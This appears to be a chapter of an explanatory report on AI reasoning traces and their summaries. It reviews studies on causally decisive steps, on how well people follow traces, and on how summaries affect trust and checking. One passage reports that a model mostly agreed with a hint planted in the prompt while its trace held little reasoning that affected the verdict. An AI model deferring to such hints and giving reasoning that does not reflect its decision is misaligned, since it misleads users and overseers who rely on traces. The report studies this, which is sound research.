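In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. This step had an advantage of zero, meaning that it did not change the probability of the model's final answer. Later the model wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Both steps look like routine checks from their wording.

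Steps like the second one are rare. In the main test, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify these steps from the text alone. On their scale, random guessing scores about 0.02, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of that limit. Models trained for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones.

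The higher scores on wrong answers may partly reflect an easy clue, since the decisive step in those solutions often stated the answer. The solutions came from small models working on mathematics, and there were no human judges. A necessary step can have an advantage of zero, because writing down a calculation that the model would produce every time changes no probabilities.

Du and colleagues used the same method to study hints. They gave a small model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When the prompt suggested that the author had done nothing wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. So a trace can openly mention a hint and still contain only reasoning that did not affect the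 outcome.

### How well people follow a trace

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports a test of whether people can tell how the steps of a reasoning trace depend on one another. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote the traces for 15 school mathematics problems. To find the dependencies, the researchers removed one sentence, kept the others and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one.

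Eighty people then answered 50 questions. Each question showed part of a trace and asked which of four earlier sentences the last one depended on. Participants could also see how the last sentence would have begun if the correct earlier sentence had been absent. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Experience with AI and a scientific education made no significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

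One of the questions shows why the task was so hard. The model has to work out the weekly distance for a runner who does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The last sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is a remark that the model will break the problem down step by step, although the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem is a natural choice. Removing the remark led the model to write something else, but removing the numbers changed nothing, presumably because the model could still find them in the problem.

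The result therefore depends on how "depends on" is defined. Deleting one of two sources of the same information has no effect, as when "superb" was deleted from a film review but "delightful" remained. A participant who chose the sentence with the numbers may have correctly identified where the information appeared and only misjudged the effect of deleting it. The test also left out the second-to-last sentence, which is often the most obvious candidate.

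Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, so people may be able to follow some models' traces to a limited extent. Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace is something to investigate by experiment, not an explanation to take at face value. A user who has only the summary would find that advice difficult to follow.

### From the trace to the summary

Summarising a trace means deciding which steps to keep. In the main test by Du and colleagues, 1.8% of steps changed the likely answer. At that rate, a trace of 200 steps contains about four such steps. A model that writes a summary from the text alone has much the same problem as the judges in that study, who could seldom find these steps in correct solutions, and it may instead keep the steps that sound important. This is a reason to doubt summaries, but Du and colleagues did not test any, so their results do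 not show that summaries usually omit the decisive steps.

The two-model test from the refusal letters also works for summaries. Suppose one trace for the refused loan contains a long discussion of the applicant's postcode before it turns to income and debt, and another never mentions the postcode. If both traces produce the same summary, the bank employee cannot tell from it whether location counted. Showing the full trace would solve the problem here, but not if the model had relied on the postcode without writing about it.

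The public documentation for commercial models doesn't offer outsiders the full reasoning traces, so only the developers can compare them with the summaries. Independent researchers can summarise an open model's traces and look for what is missing, but their findings would not necessarily apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's summaries.

### Summaries raise trust but not performance

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how summaries affect the people who read them. In the study, 559 participants worked on ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that answered five correctly. One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems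 they had solved.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the first two groups is the most reliable because both used GPT-5. The summaries did not significantly change how many problems people solved, but they raised trust by about a fifth of a point. The model was equally accurate on these problems in both groups, so better answers cannot explain the extra trust. Only the groups that saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem, which may have affected how they felt about the AI.

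The third group, which saw full traces, scored lower, but this does not show that a full trace is worse than a summary of the same trace. GPT-5's full trace is hidden, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote and how they answered follow-up questions. The button was another difference between the groups.

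Participants' comments suggest that long traces might do harm by leading people to rely on the AI's answers. About 35% of the group with full traces used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the group with summaries. Copying every answer from the AI would have given a score of five, and the group with full traces scored closest to that. Some people found the traces too long or confusing, and at least one asked the AI for a shorter version.

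No format corrected people's overconfidence. All three groups believed they had solved about eight problems, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Participants were five to seven points out of 100 more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and the format did not affect this difference. People who found the AI more interesting and exciting to use overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people treat a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign of their own success, but the experiment cannot establish this as the cause because it did not vary how enjoyable the AI was.

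### Formats people like and formats that help them check

In this experiment, people had to solve the problems themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) looked more directly at how people check a model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors and chose the format they preferred.

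| Format | Preferred by | Saw an error in a correct solution | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Solution chosen by vote from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

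Plans, the most popular format, were much less useful for finding errors than plain reasoning. The reported percentages are consistent with 12 of 21 people locating the error with a plan and 21 of 22 with plain reasoning, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The evidence on false alarms is weaker, since the rates of 19.2% and 7.7% are consistent with 5 and 2 people out of 26. Plans were more popular than plain reasoning by only two people out of 50, so the study does not show that people prefer them, but it does show that popularity is a poor guide to how well a format supports checking.

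People also misjudged which format helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which of the six formats best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest rate of false alarms. None of the formats was a summary of a hidden trace, so the results apply to summaries only by analogy. A developer who designs summaries by asking users what they like could also misjudge which format helps them.

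Seeing more of a model's reasoning does not necessarily help people who can already check an answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's visible justification. With so few students, this small difference may be due to chance.

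Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the justifications more useful, using language models as judges. Changing the style or expressing the model's confidence did not help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. For mathematics, comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewriting it to point out inconsistencies did help. A summary that only shortens and rewords one trace cannot point out inconsistencies with other attempts.
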